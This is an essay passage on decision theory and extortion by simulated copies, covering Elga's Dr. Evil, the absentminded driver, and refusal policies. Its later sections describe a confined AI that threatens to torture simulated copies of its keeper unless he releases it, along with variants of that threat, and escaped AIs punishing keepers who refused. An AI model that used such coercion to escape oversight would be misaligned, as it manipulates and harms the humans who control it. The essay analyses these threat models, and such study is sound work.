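Schwarz, who rejects functional decision theory, discusses a case of ordinary blackmail. A woman has discovered a man's secret and demands money. He could expose her as a blackmailer, but the secret would then come out too, which would hurt him more than paying. If she had known that he would expose her, she would have left him alone. According to functional decision theory, he should expose her. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a way of deciding by how well people who use it fare, and blackmailers avoid people who are known to expose them. Schwarz objects that she is already blackmailing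 him. He can no longer choose to be left alone, so it doesn't help him that she would have left a different sort of man alone.

Schwarz also imagines a man deciding whether to have children. He knows that children would make him miserable, but his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. The theory therefore implies that he should have children, although doing so can't affect whether he was born.

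Dup is in a similar position. If the PDF had known that everyone with Dr. Evil's mind would refuse, it would probably not have made Dup. A Dup who is glad to exist could use functional decision theory to argue for surrender, because the PDF makes copies of people who yield and treats those copies well. So whether the theory favours refusal depends on whose interests the policy should serve. Refusal is best if the policy should serve the interests Dr. Evil had in the evening, but if it should serve everyone who reads the letter, the best choice depends on the numbers.

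Armstrong describes his anthropic decision theory as the version of updateless and functional decision theory that deals with self-locating beliefs. In this theory, the answer also depends on how much the copies care about one another. The theory relies on what he calls *self-confirming linkings*. If each copy believes that the others will decide as it does, and reasons from that belief, they will all decide alike and the belief will be true.

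### The driver who forgets

Game theorists study a similar conflict in games of *imperfect recall*, in which a player forgets something he used to know. The best-known example is the absentminded driver, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The second exit from the motorway leads home and is worth 4 to him. The first leads somewhere dangerous and is worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and at either one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

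The driver gets 0 if he plans to leave at any exit he sees and 1 if he plans to keep driving, so he sets off intending to keep driving. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving now seems to be worth 2, the average of 0 and 4, while driving on is worth only 1. He therefore wants to abandon his plan, even though he expected everything that has happened.

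*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) compares three standards for a plan like the driver's. A plan is *ex ante optimal* if it has the highest expected payoff at the outset. It is a *causal equilibrium* if the driver would never want to depart from it at one exit while keeping to it at the other. It is an *evidential equilibrium* if he would never want to depart from it assuming he would make the same change at both exits. The plan to keep driving is not a causal equilibrium, for the reason just given. An evidential theorist reasons that if he leaves here, he also leaves at the first exit and gets 0.

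The causal theorist's difficulty disappears if the driver can randomise. His best plan is to drive on with probability 2/3 at each exit, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. He then always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3. If he sets his credences in proportion to these probabilities, as someone who answers 1/3 in the Sleeping Beauty problem would, his credence that he is at the first exit is 0.6. Leaving and driving on then both have an expected payoff of 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that, with credences of this kind, the causal equilibria are exactly the plans that meet the standard mathematical conditions for a maximum. The best plan always meets these conditions, so it is always a causal equilibrium.

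Other plans can meet them too. Suppose the PDF has made nine copies, and will torture those who refuse only if at least one of the ten readers surrenders. All ten want to minimize their total loss, with t = 100 and c = 150. If everyone refuses, nobody loses anything. But a causal theorist who expects the others to surrender calculates that refusing has a 0.9 chance of adding a loss of 100 and a 0.1 chance of saving 150, so he surrenders too. Everyone surrendering is therefore a causal equilibrium, although it leads to a total loss of 150. Armstrong's linkings lead the readers to compare only the outcomes in which they all act alike, and so to refuse.

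*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends both kinds of equilibrium to games with several players, including teams whose members can't communicate freely. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) studies forgetting as a problem in its own right and uses the causal approach for cases like the driver's. Much of this research is about how hard the plans are to compute, which isn't an obstacle for someone choosing between refusal and surrender.

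The models don't remove Dr. Evil's conflict, however. The driver has trouble coordinating with himself, but he is one man with one payoff, and at the exit he still wants what he wanted in the bar. If the readers of the letter shared a payoff, the best policy in the evening would still be best in the morning. They would all aim to surrender if the payoff was their total loss and Nt was greater than c, and they would all aim to refuse if only the original's fate counted. In Elga's story, each reader wants to protect himself, so Dr. Evil and Dup have different interests, and neither knows which interests are his own.

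### A threat from a confined AI

In 2010, Armstrong described a threat like Elga's in a conversation between a confined AI and its keeper, who has so far declined to release it. The AI tells him that unless he lets it out, it will create several million perfect conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. It adds that it will put each copy in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago, reproduce his experiences since then, and torture only those who decide not to release it. Then it asks how certain he is that he is outside the box. Armstrong also asks what the keeper should do if he knows from the AI's design that it is trustworthy, which makes the case more like Elga's.

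The keeper's position differs from Dr. Evil's because releasing a hostile AI could be a catastrophe for everyone. The keeper presumably wants to prevent that whether he is the original or a copy. Suppose he is an evidential theorist who otherwise fears only for himself, and he would accept torture to prevent the catastrophe. Then, as with Dr. Evil's plan, no number of copies would persuade him to release the AI. If he instead minds the torture of every copy as much as his own, and there are three million copies, he should refuse if he thinks releasing the AI would be more than three million times as bad as torturing one person.

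The AI says that it *will* create copies of the keeper. A keeper who is sure he will switch it off at once can conclude that he isn't a copy, because the AI will never make any, but a keeper who expects to leave it running can't. Wei Dai, who took part in the online discussion of the case, pointed out that the AI could block this reasoning by saying that it has already simulated the keeper, and that by the time the original decides, it will already have tortured or spared the copies.

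The blogger Scott Alexander later retold the case under the name *simulation capture*. In his version, the AI made a million copies of the keeper five minutes ago, all hearing the same message as the original. He expects that all of them, including the original, will probably do what the AI wants. He also suggests a stranger possibility, based on the view Bostrom calls Unification, that the keeper has a single stream of experience running both outside the AI and in a million places inside it. If the AI then makes the copies' experiences slightly different from the original's, Alexander says, 99.9999% of the keeper is in the simulation. But this figure assumes that a consciousness divides in proportion to the number of places where it is running, which doesn't follow from there being only one consciousness.

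Another participant in the discussion proposed a version aimed at evidential theorists. The AI will create simulated people only if the real keeper refuses, and it will torture all of them whatever they decide. A causal theorist who cares only about himself should refuse, because if he is simulated, nothing he does can save him, and if he is real, he loses c by releasing the AI. A selfish evidential theorist who thinks that everyone in his situation will choose alike concludes that if he refuses, the real keeper has refused too, so the simulated people exist and he is probably one of them. With N = 9, t = 100 and c = 40, he expects to lose 90 by refusing and 40 by releasing the AI, so he releases it. The simulated people don't have to be exact copies of the keeper, but they must face the same choice and be unable to tell that they are simulated.

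### Whether refusers escape the threat

In reply to Armstrong's case, Yudkowsky said that he always presses the reset button in such situations, and so will never find himself in one. He explained that an AI that knows him well enough to simulate him also knows that he would switch it off, and so has no reason to make the threat or carry it out. He said he wasn't relying on switching the AI off before it could torture anyone, since it might already have done so.

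This can make refusal the better policy even for someone who would have reason to surrender once the threat arrived. Suppose a threatener targets a yielder with probability s and a refuser with probability f. If every copy's torture counts as much as the original's would, a yielder expects to lose sc and a refuser expects to lose fNt, so refusing is the better policy only if fNt is less than sc. With N = 9, t = 100, c = 150 and s = 0.5, the expected losses are 75 for yielding and 900f for refusing, so f must be below about 0.083. A reputation for refusing would therefore have to prevent more than five in six of the threats that yielders face. If it prevented none, f would equal s, and refusing would be better only if Nt was less than c.

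The answer also depends on how much the copies matter. If only the original's fate counts, refusing is always the better choice, because a refuser loses nothing even if the threatener tortures every copy.

| How much each copy's torture counts | Expected loss from yielding | Expected loss from refusing | Refusing is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 75 | 0 | Always |
| A twentieth as much as the original's | 75 | 45f | Always |
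| Half as much | 75 | 450f | f is below 0.167 |
| Just as much | 75 | 900f | f is below 0.083 |

These figures ignore any benefit a copy gets from existing. Suppose a well-treated copy's life is worth 10 to him, and that this counts in favour of a policy that leads the PDF to create him. With every copy counting fully, f would have to be below about 0.037 for refusing to be better. If such a life is worth 20, yielding is better even if nobody threatens refusers, because nine good lives are worth 180 and the original loses 150. Someone who thinks that creating happy people makes the world better needs to explain why this isn't a reason to give in to extortion.

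Yudkowsky's reply is stronger against a threatener who makes copies than against an ordinary extortionist, who has to guess how his victim will react. The PDF could show its letter to a test copy of Dr. Evil and see what he does. Such a test can also give a causal theorist a reason to refuse, if he wants the plan to succeed whoever he is. Suppose t is 100, c is 90, and there is one threatened copy. Without a test, he expects to lose 50 by refusing and 45 by surrendering, so he surrenders. Now suppose the PDF will first try the letter on a test copy, whom it won't hurt. It will make the threatened copy and write to Dr. Evil only if the test copy surrenders. The recipient could be the test copy, the threatened copy or Dr. Evil.

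If he expects the other two to surrender, refusing now has an expected loss of about 33, and surrendering has an expected loss of 60 because it ruins the plan if he is the original or the test copy. He should therefore refuse. The PDF could reverse this by making more threatened copies, since each one makes it less likely that the recipient's choice affects the plan.

### Threats that come anyway

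A policy of refusal does not deter a threatener who ignores policies, and a threatener can gain by ignoring them. In the game described earlier, the PDF gained 1,000 if the original surrendered and lost 1 for each copy it tortured. Suppose it commits to torturing nine copies if everyone refuses, without finding out Dr. Evil's policy. It gains on average if the chance that he surrenders is above about 0.9%, so to deter it, Dr. Evil would have to convince it that he was more than 99% certain to refuse. Deterrence is much easier if the PDF would have to torture a million copies, since it would then need to be about 99.9% sure that he would surrender.

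People seldom have policies as firm as this. A keeper may sincerely say that he would refuse, then waver when he thinks he might be about to suffer for a thousand years. A threatener who can predict this has no reason to be deterred by what the keeper says, so resolving to refuse helps only if the keeper would stick to it.

A threatener may misjudge a firm refuser and threaten him anyway. With the figures in the table and every copy counting fully, refusing is the better policy if such mistakes put f at 0.05, since the expected loss is then 45. If they put f at 0.1, the expected loss is 90 and yielding is better. A refuser who is threatened by mistake must either let the copies suffer for someone else's error or abandon the policy that was supposed to prevent the threat.

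The threatener can also adopt a policy in advance. One participant in the discussion of Armstrong's case argued that anyone who expects to commit extortion should publicly commit now to ignoring all commitments to refuse. Whoever commits first has the advantage, so each side is under pressure to commit before it knows what the other has done. If both commit, the copies suffer and neither side gains.

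A commitment to refuse can itself look like a threat. A victim who says "if you send that letter, I will make sure we both suffer" is trying to control the threatener's behaviour, just as the threatener is trying to control his. A threatener who also has a policy of not giving in to threats might send the letter anyway. So the advice to follow the best policy doesn't by itself determine who should back down.

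Dr. Evil could also avoid committing second by refusing to examine any proof that the PDF has bound itself, since he is better off if it can't bind itself in a way he will notice. The PDF could answer that it has already committed to torturing the copies of anyone who doesn't look. But this gives Dr. Evil a reason to look only if he already believes it, which again raises the question of why he should have let himself be convinced.

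### Extortion and trade

Someone who refused every conditional offer would avoid extortion but also miss out on ordinary trade. Yudkowsky thought it obvious that the right policy was to ignore blackmail and accept trades that benefit both sides, but admitted that he didn't know how to derive this from updateless decision theory or related theories. Part of the difficulty is that "surrender and I won't torture you" and "pay me and I will mend your roof" have the same form, since each speaker offers to do something the listener prefers in return for something the speaker wants.

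A natural way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen if each side went about its own business. The roofer would leave your roof alone, and the PDF wouldn't make copies of Dr. Evil. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* questions whether anything in the decision problem picks out this baseline. Without a baseline, not blowing up someone's car could count as a gift. The post suggests that "blackmail" may just be the label people give to offers they intuitively feel they should reject. If so, the rule "don't respond to blackmail" leaves the hard part, deciding which offers count as blackmail, to an unexplained intuition.

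A more precise test is to ask what the other party would do if he thought you didn't respond to incentives. The PDF would have no reason to make Dup or hurt him, so its letter is extortion. A sadist would torture the copies anyway, so his offer to spare those who surrender counts as a trade. But this test rewards cruelty, because a threatener who knew that Dr. Evil used it could try to make himself enjoy torture so that his threats would count as offers. One could also ask why he came to enjoy it, but it isn't obvious how far back to look, since he might have changed himself long before he chose a victim.

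*Factors of extortion scenarios* looks for a difference between extortion and ordinary bargaining in how other people respond. A single act of extortion can resemble bargaining, but making threats shows that someone is willing to be highly uncooperative. Others may then cooperate less with him, and he may lose the chance to trade with his victim in future. These effects give some threateners, unlike honest traders, a reason to hold back. They matter much less to a confined AI that expects to need nobody's cooperation once it is free.

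Offers that benefit both sides can still be unfair, and if someone accepts every such offer, others have a reason to keep nearly all the gains. One proposed remedy is to accept unfair offers only some of the time. Suppose two people have twelve coins to share and lose them all if they can't agree. If one proposes to keep seven, the other accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7. The proposer then expects slightly less than six coins, so he gains nothing by asking for more than half, and most such offers still go through.

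The same reasoning applies to a threat. If it costs the PDF 50 to prepare and carry out its threat, and it gains 1,000 from a surrender, Dr. Evil can make the threat unprofitable by surrendering slightly less than 5% of the time. If the PDF threatens him anyway, this policy barely reduces the suffering compared with always refusing.

### Nelson's proposal to deter a hostile AI

In 2007, three years before Armstrong's case, Rolf Nelson proposed using the possibility of simulation to protect people from an AI. People would promise that if they ever had a powerful AI on their side, they would use it to simulate hostile AIs in a world like ours. They would reward or punish each simulated AI according to how it treated the people around it. A real hostile AI couldn't be sure it wasn't one of these simulations, so it might spare humanity in case it was.

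Nelson called this only a possible last line of defence and listed ways it could fail. For example, an AI might destroy the world before considering whether it was in a simulation. He later added that the promise might still do some good if the AI changed its mind afterwards.

If an AI refuses to give in to extortion, threatening to punish its simulated copies shouldn't work any better than Armstrong's threat does on a keeper who always refuses. A reward for sparing people is closer to a trade, and the AI may accept it even if it thinks it is unlikely to be in a simulation. Suppose leaving the Earth alone would cost it a millionth of everything it could otherwise obtain, and the promised reward is worth a hundredth. By the same calculation as for Dr. Evil, it should spare the Earth if its credence that it is in one of the simulations is above about 1 in 10,000.

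The promise still has to be believable. People can keep it only if they end up with a powerful AI that serves them, and a hostile AI may be better than they are at judging how likely that outcome was. Once they had such an AI, they would gain nothing from running the simulations, so they would have as little reason to keep their word as the PDF has once its ten minutes are up. A hostile AI might also do calculations too large for any simulator to reproduce, which would give it the kind of sign Dr. Evil could use to tell himself apart from his copies.

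Some people have hoped, on similar grounds, that an AI indifferent to human welfare would leave humanity a few stars. Critics reply that this misunderstands the theories behind it, because an agent that follows a policy chosen in advance isn't thereby generous and would give something up only if it expected to gain. Hostile AIs could also make promises of their own. A participant in the discussion of Armstrong's case suggested that an AI that escaped might simulate keepers and torture those who had refused to release other AIs with the same goals. A keeper would then face a possible threat from AIs that don't yet exist, which he couldn't remove by switching off the one in front of him.
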